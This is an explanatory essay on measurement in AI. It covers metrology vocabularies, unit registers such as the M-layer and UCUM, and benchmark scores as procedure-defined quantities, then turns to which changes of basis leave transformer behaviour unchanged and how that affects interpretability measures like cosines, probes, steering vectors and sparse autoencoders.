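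AI evaluations depend heavily on examinations of this sort. Before anyone can compute an attack success rate, a person or a program has to label each output as prohibited or not. The label is a nominal property, and the rate is one count of labels divided by another. If two laboratories use graders with different standards, their rates have the same name and unit but no common reference.

The fourth edition isn't final. In January 2026 the JCGM decided to put it to a vote of its member organisations. If they accept it, the editors will consider only editorial comments before publication and keep technical ones for a later edition. ISO and IEC held a ballot on the text as a draft guide from 21 April to 14 July 2026, but the result doesn't appear to be public. The ISO/IEC draft's statement that the national bodies have already adopted it is template wording, in a foreword that still has a row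 of x's where the main changes should be listed.

### A register of permitted conversions

The M-layer, a design by the metrologists Blair Hall and Mark Kuster, turns the distinctions in a metrology vocabulary into data that a program can check before, for example, subtracting a reflectance from an accuracy. A small Python library demonstrates the design. Each measurement has a value, a scale and, optionally, an "aspect", its term for a kind of quantity. The scale combines a unit with a scale type, so degrees Celsius appear twice, as an interval scale for temperatures and as a ratio scale for temperature differences. Aspects needn't be physical, and the documentation mentions students' intelligence as a possible one.

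In the M-layer, every scale and aspect has a unique identifier in a central register, which also lists the legitimate conversions and casts. A conversion applies an admissible transformation, for instance from metres to millimetres. A cast can change the aspect or the scale type, and the user has to request it explicitly. The library looks up each conversion in the register rather than working out whether it makes sense, and returns an error if there is no entry.

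In M-layer's *Examples*, a user enters 72 °F without stating an aspect, which here means whether the value is a temperature or a difference between two temperatures. The library converts it to 22.2 °C and then to 295.4 K, but refuses to convert it back to Celsius because the number and unit are the same for either aspect. If 295.4 K is a temperature, it equals 22.2 °C, because the Celsius scale has its zero at 273.15 K. If it is a difference, it equals 295.4 °C, because a kelvin and a Celsius degree are the same size.

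A person who watched the first step knows that the value is a temperature, because 72 on the Fahrenheit interval scale can't be anything else. The library loses this information when it converts to kelvin. The user can restore it by casting the value to a thermodynamic temperature, and the conversion then gives 22.2 °C. Attaching the aspect to the original reading is easier, because the aspect then stays attached through every later conversion.

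The library refuses some conversions between units such as the hertz and the becquerel, either because it lacks information or because the information it has rules the conversion out. It converts 96 becquerels to 96 per second, because every becquerel is one decay per second. It won't convert the result back until the user declares that the number is an activity, since a bare "per second" could equally be a frequency. If the user instead enters 110 hertz and declares from the start that it is a frequency, the library converts it to 110 per second and back to hertz, but not to becquerels, and the error message names the aspect "frequency".

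Kinds can also permit a conversion that a unit checker would reject. Spectroscopists describe a photon's energy in electronvolts, terahertz or nanometres, which are units of energy, frequency and length. A photon's frequency is proportional to its energy, so the library converts 1 electronvolt to 241.8 terahertz if the aspect is photon energy. The same conversion would be meaningless for the energy in a battery.

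Converting electronvolts to nanometres requires a cast, because a photon's wavelength is inversely proportional to its energy. Photons of 1 and 3 electronvolts have wavelengths of about 1,240 and 413 nanometres. Their average energy is 2 electronvolts, which corresponds to 620 nanometres, but their average wavelength is 827 nanometres. Anyone who asks for "the average photon" therefore has to specify whether to average energy or wavelength. An explicit cast at least makes the change of variable visible in the code.

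The library gives reflectance and transmittance the same scale but different aspects, so comparing their labels returns "false". A program that adds or averages values would still need a rule that checks those labels and specifies when a sum is legitimate, such as adding reflectance and transmittance to get "light not absorbed".

This design needs more human work than the unit checkers of programming languages. Someone has to enter in the register that photon energy may be converted to a frequency, because that can't be calculated from lists of exponents. The library also relies on users to declare aspects correctly. If someone enters a pulse as 1.2 per second and casts it to becquerels as an activity, the mistake can't be detected from the number. The M-layer is still stricter than `as!` in the graphics language Gator, because the register limits which casts are available and the declared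 aspect stays in the result, where a reader can see and challenge it.

### Quantities that exist only through a procedure

Medicine has many quantities that no combination of metres, kilograms and seconds can express. A tuberculin unit, for example, is a dose of the extract that doctors inject in a skin test for tuberculosis, and laboratories standardise the dose by the reaction it causes rather than by its mass. Such procedure-defined quantities have no meaning apart from the procedure that produces them. They are a problem for the Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), a system of unit codes for electronic records.

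UCUM's *Procedure Defined Units* explains the problem with an invented case. If each person loses 10 hairs an hour and a million hairs lie on the floor of a room after two hours, the room must have held 1,000,000 / (10 × 2) = 50,000 people. As long as everyone accepts this rate, collecting hair is an indirect way of counting people. Then an expert objects that the hair shows only how much hair people lost. The users respond by defining a "hair equivalent unit" (HEU), the amount of people who lose 10 million hairs in one hour. At 10 hairs each, that would be a million people, but the users created the unit only because the expert rejected this conversion, so it measures a separate quantity.

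Two units belong to the same dimension if a fixed formula converts one into the other. No formula converts the HEU into a number of people, or the tuberculin unit into the allergy unit, so each procedure-defined unit is its own dimension. A unit checker would need an exponent for each of these in addition to the usual seven. UCUM already has 103 such units, and each new procedure would add another.

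UCUM currently marks these units as "arbitrary" and blocks every conversion that involves them, so nobody can mistake one tuberculin unit for one allergy unit. The block also stops software from converting 1,000 HEU to 1 kHEU, even though that is the same unit with a prefix. UCUM's developers say this is the best they can do for now and that they still need a final solution. They also have to make exceptions for spelling, because the codes IU and iU both stand for the international unit and a strict check would treat them as different.

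One option is to extend the list of exponents and store only the nonzero entries. HEU and kHEU would then have the same list and differ by a factor of 1,000. But as the developers point out, some arbitrary units may not be on a ratio scale, and on an ordinal scale "a thousand times as much" means nothing. A tool that also recorded the scale type, as the M-layer does, could allow the prefix for some units and refuse it for others. A more radical option is to blacklist the arbitrary units on the ground that they add nothing to plain numbers. Without the units, however, a program couldn't distinguish a tuberculin reading from an allergy reading.

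A score of 0.6 on an AI reasoning benchmark is the share of questions that a model answered correctly with a certain prompt, number of attempts and grading rule. The score is only indirect evidence of the model's reasoning ability, and no fixed factor converts it into that ability or into a score on another benchmark. Yet all these scores have the unit one, and any spreadsheet can subtract one from another.

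If a tool treated each benchmark procedure as a separate dimension, it would refuse to subtract 0.4 on one benchmark from 0.6 on another. It should still accept that 0.6 and 60% are the same score, or it would repeat UCUM's difficulty with the kHEU. To do so, it needs the scale type, which depends on what the user takes the score to measure. If the score measures the share of questions answered correctly, ratios are meaningful, because a model that scores 0.6 answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 0.3. If it measures ability, the scale may be only ordinal, since the additional questions may have been much harder. The tool could therefore accept the claim that one model gave twice as many correct answers as another but refuse the claim that it is twice as able.

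Deciding what counts as the same procedure is harder. If every change to a prompt's wording creates a new dimension, laboratories will rarely be able to compare anything. If only the benchmark's name matters, a tool will accept comparisons between scores that came from different grading rules. For Rockwell hardness, engineers agreed that the scale's letter would identify the indenting point and the loads, while calibration would account for differences between makes of machine. AI evaluators would need a similar agreement about which details belong in the name of a score.

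### Metrologists turn to AI

A second JCGM working group maintains the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). In November 2025 it held a workshop on AI with four speakers from national metrology institutes. One of the main conclusions listed in the JCGM minutes is the need for a terminology that both metrologists and AI researchers recognise. A register of AI quantities would depend on this shared terminology. It could have a single entry for "attack success rate" only if laboratories agreed on what to count, and would otherwise need an entry for every counting rule.

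The workshop also drew attention to uncertainty in classification, where the usual statistics fail. Suppose a classifier gives a satellite image a probability of 0.5 of showing forest, 0.1 water and 0.4 a city. If the program codes these classes as 1, 2 and 3, the standard deviation is 0.94. Swapping the codes for water and city lowers it to 0.66, although the classification is just as uncertain. The standard deviation changes because it depends on the codes, which are only nominal. Invariant measures include the probability of the most likely class and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes and is 1.36 bits with either coding.

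In 2025, Bilson, Cox and colleagues proposed a framework based on quantities of this type. It expresses the uncertainty of a nominal property through the probabilities of all the classes and summaries of those probabilities, and would extend the GUM to machine-learning classifiers. It addresses the uncertainty of a classifier's label, but not whether two laboratories mean the same thing by that label.

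Metrologists haven't yet agreed on the underlying terms. In 2025 the GUM group and the VIM group discussed redefining measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about a quantity's value after measurement. About 450 people gave their opinion at a webinar in July. Two thirds were in favour, but half wanted more justification. The VIM group kept the older, mathematical definition in its draft and took the definition of examination uncertainty from the clinical vocabulary.

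*AI in a metrology context* (2026), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), announced a workshop to be held there on 11 March 2026, with a session on how to assess AI systems and a parallel track on AI safety. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of AI safety research priorities, calls for a metrology of AI risk.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) argues in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that such institutes should take a leading part in building confidence in AI. It has since set up a Centre for AI Measurement, with an opening event dated 10 November (NPL, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*). In September 2026, the centre asked for evidence to help it decide which testing problems to take up first. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that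 organisations may use the same system with different data, workflows and degrees of human oversight. A prospective user therefore needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty of its result and how far that result applies elsewhere.

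## Which changes of basis leave a neural network's behaviour unchanged?

A change of basis inside a neural network is admissible if the weights can change with it so that every output stays the same. Researchers often call the freedom to make such changes gauge freedom, a term from physics. Anyone who knows the architecture can derive the admissible changes, whereas AI evaluators have to agree on which details make two benchmark procedures the same. The admissible changes differ from one part of a network to the next, so a tool needs information about where in the network a number comes from.

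### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer calculates updates from the residual stream and adds them back to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into one score for each possible next token.

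Before calculating an update, the model normalises a copy of the stream. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the coordinates' mean from each coordinate, then does the same division. Both then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain.

The first update in a layer comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. An attention head has four matrices. The query matrix *Q* and the key matrix *K* turn each token's normalised vector into a shorter query and key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the scores determine how much each other token contributes to the update. The value matrix *V* computes a value for each token, the head takes a weighted average of the values, and the output matrix *O* turns that average into an update.

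The second update comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies the normalised vector by one matrix, applies a fixed function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by another matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons. The function can be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smooth alternative such as GELU or SiLU.

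### The basic symmetry

Let *h* be any vector of activations, and let the next step multiply it by a matrix *W*. Choose an invertible matrix *D*, replace *h* by *Dh*, and replace *W* by *WD*⁻¹. The result is the same as before:

(*WD*⁻¹)(*Dh*) = *Wh*.

If *h* is (3, 1) and *W* is the single row (2, 5), the output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. Let *D* multiply the second coordinate by 10. The activations become (3, 10), the weights become (2, 0.5), and the output is still 6 + 5 = 11. Cain (2026) concludes in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that the coordinates of a representation have no meaning of their own.

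The derivation assumes that only a linear step uses *h*. The earlier part of the network must also be able to produce *Dh*. If *h* is a matrix product *Mx*, replacing *M* with *DM* does this. In a transformer, normalisation, elementwise functions and the addition of updates restrict the choice of *D*.

| Site | Permitted transformations | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Activations between two linear steps | any invertible *D* | (*WD*⁻¹)(*Dh*) = *Wh* |
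| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded into the weights | rotations and reflections *R*, and a uniform rescaling, the same in every layer | RMSNorm(*Rx*) = *R* RMSNorm(*x*), and *Rx* + *Ry* = *R*(*x* + *y*) |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains folded in | as for RMSNorm, but *R* must also preserve the all-ones direction | *R* then commutes with subtracting the mean |
| Values in an attention head | any invertible *S* | (*OS*⁻¹)(*SV*) = *OV* |
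| Queries and keys, without rotary position embedding | any invertible *A* for queries, with *A*⁻ᵀ for keys | (*Aq*)ᵀ(*A*⁻ᵀ*k*) = *q*ᵀ*k* |
| Queries and keys, with rotary position embedding | one rotation and one positive rescaling for each pair of coordinates | these commute with the rotations that encode position |
| ReLU neurons | permutations and positive rescalings | ReLU(*sz*) = *s* ReLU(*z*) for *s* > 0 |
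| GELU neurons | permutations | the same function applies to every neuron |

### The residual stream

A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. Stretching one axis changes the length by a factor that depends on the vector's direction. If *D* multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the vector (3, 4) becomes 8.0 times as long, while (4, 3) becomes only 6.1 times as long. RMSNorm divides by these lengths, and no fixed change to the weights can compensate for a factor that varies with the input.

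*ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) gives the rule for adjusting the weights when the residual stream is rotated by *R*. Every matrix *W* that acts on the stream becomes *WR*ᵀ, and every matrix *W* whose output is added to the stream becomes *RW*. The rotation has to be the same in all layers because each layer adds its update to what earlier layers produced, and vectors must be written in the same basis to be added correctly.

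The gains interfere with rotations, since multiplying each coordinate by a different number doesn't commute with a rotation. One can remove them by multiplying each gain into the corresponding column of the next matrix and then setting the gain to 1. This changes no output, and afterwards every rotation and reflection leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

Uniformly rescaling the residual stream also leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. RMSNorm discards the length of its input, so doubling the initial token vectors and every update doubles the whole residual stream without changing the output (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). Angles between residual vectors and ratios of their lengths are therefore invariant, but the lengths themselves are not.

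LayerNorm imposes a further restriction. It turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) by subtracting the mean, 2, and dividing by the standard deviation, 1. A quarter turn takes (1, −1) to (1, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1). The results differ because the mean is the part of a vector that lies along the all-ones direction, and the quarter turn moves that direction. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, therefore admits only rotations and reflections that leave the all-ones vector fixed. (Reversing it is harmless as well, as when every coordinate changes sign.)

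*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the restriction by rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm. It moves the subtraction of the mean into the preceding matrices and the gains into the following ones. The rewritten network computes the same function and permits every rotation.

Gong and colleagues tested these conditions on a small transformer with random weights. A shared rotation left the predicted next-token probabilities essentially unchanged with RMSNorm and changed them only very slightly with LayerNorm. When each matrix got its own random rotation, the predictions changed significantly.

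### Inside an attention head

An attention head applies only linear operations to its values, so transforming every value by an invertible matrix *S* transforms their weighted average in the same way. If *SV* replaces the value matrix *V*, replacing the output matrix *O* with *OS*⁻¹ therefore restores the head's original update.

Attention scores are computed from dot products of queries and keys, so multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every key by 10 leaves all the scores unchanged. More generally, the queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix *A* if the keys are multiplied by its inverse transpose, *A*⁻ᵀ. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations and reflections because they apply the same matrix to queries and keys. Sidharth SS (2026), in *Your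 Query Is My Key*, derives the general case from the fact that the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product.

Many current models also use rotary position embedding (RoPE). It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. If *R*(*t*) is the combined rotation for a distance *t*, the score is *q*ᵀ*R*(*t*)*k* before the change of basis and *q*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*R*(*t*)*A*⁻ᵀ*k* after it. These are equal for all queries and keys only if *A*⁻ᵀ commutes with *R*(*t*) at every distance.

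*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out which changes of basis RoPE allows for queries and keys. If RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates at a different speed, the only changes allowed are to rotate each pair and rescale it by a positive factor. In a head with 128 coordinates, 128 numbers specify such a change, compared with 128² = 16,384 without RoPE. RoPE doesn't affect the values, so any invertible matrix can still be applied to them.

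Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that for typical weights, no other transformations of an attention layer preserve its function, apart from reordering the heads. In their tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, permitted transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, and others produced large errors.

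In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys, so they must also share a transformation. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) states that the number of free parameters in these transformations under RoPE therefore depends on the number of groups. With 32 heads of 128 coordinates in 8 groups, there are 8 × 128 = 1,024 free parameters, whereas 32 separate heads without RoPE would have 32 × 128² = 524,288.

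In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) counts 1,473,409 dimensions that these changes of basis make redundant in the smallest GPT-2, or only 1.3% of its parameters. About 1.18 million come from the attention heads and the rest from rotations of the residual stream.

Some properties of an attention head stay the same under all these changes and can be informative about what the head does. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) defines one such property, a number ρ that compares the position-dependent part of a head's scoring rule with the part that ignores position. In four models, ρ had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly a head copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

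But ρ is not invariant under every change that preserves the function. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one query can change ρ, even though it doesn't affect the head's weighted average, because the weights depend only on differences between scores. A tool would have to list this shift separately because it isn't a change of basis.

### Why a neuron differs from a residual coordinate

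Rotating the axes of an MLP's hidden layer generally changes the network's behaviour, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No matrix applied after ReLU can correct this difference for all inputs, because ReLU discards different information when the rotation comes first.

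Renumbering the neurons doesn't change the network's behaviour if the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second are reordered in the same way. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number. This doesn't work with GELU, since doubling its input doesn't double its output.

Many recent models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the output of the elementwise function by the output of a separate linear branch. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that rotations don't preserve the network's behaviour here, because neither the function nor the coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication commutes with them. A neuron's activation can still be rescaled through the linear branch.

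The claim that a certain ReLU neuron is active on French text and zero on English text therefore has a definite truth value. Any equivalent network will also contain this neuron, though possibly at a different index. The claim that the neuron is twice as active on one sentence as on another also has a definite truth value, so its activation is on a ratio scale. Asking whether it is more active than its neighbour is ill-posed, because the two neurons can be rescaled independently.

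Even the first kind of claim fails for the residual stream. "Coordinate 17 is large on French text" may be true in one network and false in another that gives identical answers, because a rotation can spread coordinate 17 over all the others. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) attributes the special status of neurons to elementwise functions, which depend on particular directions. A neuron with this status still may not represent anything a person would recognise, and training can make some residual coordinates unusual even though the architecture doesn't.

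### Activations and readouts change in opposite ways

Interpretability researchers often store steering vectors and probes as lists of numbers of the same length, but they use them differently. They add a steering vector *v* to a model's activations *h* to change the model's behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, *w*ᵀ*h*, to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true.

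When *h* becomes *Dh*, a steering vector must become *Dv*, because *D*(*h* + *v*) = *Dh* + *Dv*. The probe's weights must become *D*⁻ᵀ*w*, so that the weighted sum stays the same:

(*D*⁻ᵀ*w*)ᵀ(*Dh*) = *w*ᵀ*D*⁻¹*Dh* = *w*ᵀ*h*.

The product *w*ᵀ*v*, the amount by which the steering vector raises the probe's reading, is therefore invariant. The final matrix, which produces next-token scores, transforms the same way as a probe.

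Researchers more often report a cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If they are activations and *D* multiplies the second coordinate by 10, they become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the cosine falls to 1/√101 ≈ 0.10. If they are probe weights, the second coordinate is divided by 10 instead, and the cosine rises to 1/√1.01 ≈ 0.995.

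| Quantity | Before | After *D* = diag(1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Cosine of the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 (rounded) |
| Cosine of the steering vector (1, 1) and the probe (1, 1) | 1 | 0.20 |
| Product of that steering vector and probe | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, the two lists start out identical and become (1, 10) and (1, 0.1). Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into steering vectors that is consistent with every invertible *D* is the useless one that turns every probe into zero.

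For a rotation, *R*⁻ᵀ equals *R*, so both kinds of vector change in the same way and their cosine stays the same. A uniform rescaling makes one longer and the other shorter without changing the angle between them. It is therefore reasonable to report a cosine between a probe and a steering vector in the residual stream, but not in a head's values, queries or keys. It is also not reasonable just after the normalisation if the gains are still separate, because one can multiply a single gain by 10 and divide the matching column of every following matrix by 10 without changing the network's behaviour.

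When probe weights are used as a steering vector, the vector's length matters as well as its direction. One study that Yao and colleagues examine sets the length to a multiple of the standard deviation of the activations along the probe's direction. Rescaling all the activations by the same factor then rescales the steering vector by that factor too, so its effect stays the same.

Yao and colleagues sort other common measurements by which changes of basis preserve them. Any invertible matrix preserves the number of dimensions that a set of activations spans. Only rotations and uniform rescalings preserve cosines, the leading principal components and several popular scores of similarity between networks. Only rotations and reflections preserve distances and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions.

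### Similarity weighted by the data

The cosine changes under *D* because it relies on a fixed idea of length. A dataset can supply a measure of length that changes with the basis. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction over a dataset. When *h* becomes *Dh*, Σ becomes *D*Σ*D*ᵀ. For two activation vectors *u* and *v*,

(*Du*)ᵀ(*D*Σ*D*ᵀ)⁻¹(*Dv*) = *u*ᵀ*D*ᵀ*D*⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹*D*⁻¹*Dv* = *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*.

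So *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v* is invariant under every invertible *D*. Dividing it by the corresponding lengths, √(*u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*u*) and √(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*), gives a weighted cosine. Cain calls this calculation "whitening", which means choosing coordinates in which the data vary equally in all directions and taking the ordinary cosine there.

Suppose both coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The weighted cosine of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 0.71, the same as the ordinary cosine. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 raises its variance to 100 and turns (1, 1) into (1, 10). The weighted squared length of (1, 10) is 1 + 100/100 = 2, the same as that of (1, 1) before the change, and the weighted cosine is still 0.71.

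The weighted cosine no longer depends on the basis, but it does depend on the texts that produced the activations. If the second coordinate has a variance of 4 in the original basis on a different dataset, the squared length of (1, 1) is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, and the weighted cosine is 1/√1.25 = 0.89. A tool should name the dataset when it reports this number.

The covariance also lets us convert between probes and steering vectors, because Σ*w* changes in the same way as an activation. In practice Σ may have no inverse, for instance if the dataset contains fewer activations than there are coordinates. A common remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal, but this makes the result depend on the basis again, since the constant doesn't change with *D*.

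The best weighting depends on the purpose. To save memory, a method called KeyDiff discards stored keys by comparing their cosines. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights for the same function can lead it to discard different tokens, even with RoPE, because the pairs of coordinates can have different rescalings. They propose the distance

*d*(*k*₁, *k*₂)² = (*k*₁ − *k*₂)ᵀ Ω (*k*₁ − *k*₂),

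where Ω is the average of *qq*ᵀ over the queries in a dataset. This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. It is invariant because queries and keys change in opposite ways, and it measures what matters for deciding which keys are interchangeable.

### Changes that need a different network

All the transformations in the table of sites change the weights but keep the architecture the same. Other changes of basis preserve the network's function only if the network gains new parts. Bento and Seabra rotate the neurons of an MLP by adding a matrix multiplication to every forward pass, which made the MLP block 3.2% to 5.1% slower. They also rotate the values in attention, which adds no computation because the existing matrices absorb the rotation. Van Nierop shows that each layer could have its own rotation of the residual stream if the model multiplied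 the stream by an extra matrix before adding each update.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses such an altered network to rule out a measurement made with the Jacobian lens. The lens reads a layer through a matrix *J*, which describes how a small change in the residual stream at that layer affects the stream at the end, averaged over many inputs. If the stream is made *a* times as long at that layer and *b* times as long at the end, *J* becomes *b*/*a* times as large, but normalisation keeps the model's output the same.

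If the factor is the same in every layer, *J* doesn't change. A factor that varies with depth requires a multiplier on the stream between layers, which an ordinary transformer lacks because it carries the stream forward unchanged. Mazaheri acknowledges that the rescaled network has a different architecture, but argues that computing the same function is enough.

Mazaheri checked the calculation on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. The model's scores changed by at most 0.000014, while the average diagonal entry of *J* exactly doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20. The check needed 32-bit arithmetic because rounding alone caused a drift of about 3% in a 16-bit format. A tool that tests invariance numerically would need a tolerance suited to the model's precision.

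The result shows that the size of *J* is not a property of the function. The same reasoning would also rule out many other measurements. If we may alter the network, we can insert any invertible matrix *D* between two layers and undo it immediately afterwards. A measurement taken between the two steps would then have to stay the same for every such *D*, and cosines in the residual stream would not. Whether these cosines are invariant therefore depends on whether altered networks count, and a tool has to report which assumption it makes along with its verdict.

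One can also object that even the narrower set is too large, because training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles between its vectors are facts about that model even if other weights would have given the same outputs. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that a property that varies between equivalent sets of weights belongs to the weights and the training procedure together. Before attributing it to anything more general, researchers would have to show that it is stable when they retrain the model from different random starting points.

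## How much do interpretability readings depend on the basis?

An admissible change of basis can alter a reading. How much it would alter the readings in actual research depends on how unevenly it stretches different directions, and on whether training leaves the choice of basis open. Researchers have debated this mostly for cosine similarity, starting with its use in recommender systems.

### The dispute over cosines

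A recommender system can store a short vector, called an embedding, for every user and every film, and predict how much a user will like a film from the dot product of their embeddings. If a user has the embedding (3, 1) and two films have (2, 1) and (1, 2), the predicted scores are 7 and 5, and the cosine between the films is 0.8. Multiplying the second coordinate of every user by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every film by 10 leaves the scores unchanged but raises the cosine between the films to 0.99.

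Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that whether training removes this freedom can depend on regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model from fitting noise. They compared two versions of a linear model that differ only in this penalty. One penalises the size of a matrix product that the rescaling leaves unchanged, so every rescaled solution is equally good. The other penalises the user and film embeddings separately. In the example, rescaling raises the sum of their squared coordinates from 20 to 114, which changes the training objective. This version has only one solution, apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. But earlier experiments had found that the product penalty gives better predictions on new data, so developers have a reason to choose the version with arbitrary cosines.

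Rescaling can make the cosines absurd. If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and trained models with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable rescalings of the same solution produced very different similarities between items.

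In reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) blames the training objective rather than the cosine. If training requires every item embedding to have length 1, stretching an axis will usually give some embedding the wrong length, which rules the stretch out. Several common methods for training image and sentence embeddings normalise vectors in this way. Normalising after training doesn't help, because by then the arbitrary scaling has changed the angles.

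Bouhsine slightly overstates what the proof establishes. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5. Such exceptions disappear when many items point in varied directions, so the argument holds for realistic data.

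The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues warned only against using cosines "blindly", and had already proposed training on cosines as a remedy. Bouhsine concedes that their warning applies to embeddings trained on dot products. But a unique cosine isn't necessarily a good measure of similarity. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the version with separate penalties gives the best similarities, and the same question remains open for normalised training.

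The next-token prediction objective doesn't usually constrain the cosines between a language model's internal vectors, so whether those cosines are well defined depends on the architecture.

### How far the numbers move

Cain measured the effect in two small image classifiers by changing the basis of a hidden layer with an invertible matrix *D* and adjusting the final matrix to compensate. The predictions stayed the same for every image, and the scores behind them changed by only about 0.00001.

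| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | two-layer perceptron | small convolutional network, 68% accurate |
| Mean absolute change in cosine | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.721 | 0.723 |

The last row compares each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. About 1.6 of the ten were replaced, or 16%. Cain concludes that roughly 28% changed, but that figure is one minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. The overlap here is 0.72, which falls between the values for eight shared neighbours (8/12 = 0.67) and nine (9/11 = 0.82).

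Cain then varied the strength of the transformation on the CIFAR-10 network, measured by the condition number κ, which is the largest factor by which *D* stretches any direction divided by the smallest. The cosines didn't change at κ = 1, but at κ = 20 they changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour.

These figures have little bearing on a transformer's residual stream. In Cain's networks, every invertible *D* is admissible because the layer feeds only a linear classifier. In the residual stream, the changes that normalisation permits have a condition number (κ) of 1 and don't change cosines. The result is more relevant to the values in an attention head, where *D* can have any condition number. Even there, the size of the shift depends on the matrix the experimenter chose, so it doesn't measure how much trained networks differ from one another.

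Whitening would fix the coordinates, but it can also change them drastically. In the digits network the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening has a condition number of √(36.6/0.015), or about 49. Two researchers who compute cosines for the same layer, one with whitening and one without, may therefore get considerably different values, and both would be right in their own coordinates.

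### Models trained from different random seeds

Rotations leave angles within one model unchanged, but they cause problems when researchers apply a tool from one model to another. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained with a different random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy's residual stream, applied it to the others, and measured success by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

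The transfer failed, with explained variance negative at every point from the output of the third layer onwards and as low as −2.11. McCann then used one batch of text to fit the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. With the activations rotated, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were large and, on several tests, indistinguishable from random ones.

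The basis can also drift within a single training run. An autoencoder trained on layer 3 at step 3,000 scored −0.86 at step 143,000, and a fitted rotation raised the score to 0.73. This result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, so it doesn't show how much the basis usually drifts. Anyone who saves a list of directions should at least record which checkpoint it came from.

But good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are the same. In a tiny model that McCann trained on bracket sequences, an autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation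 accounts for most of the failed reconstruction, but for much less of the difference in when individual features are active.

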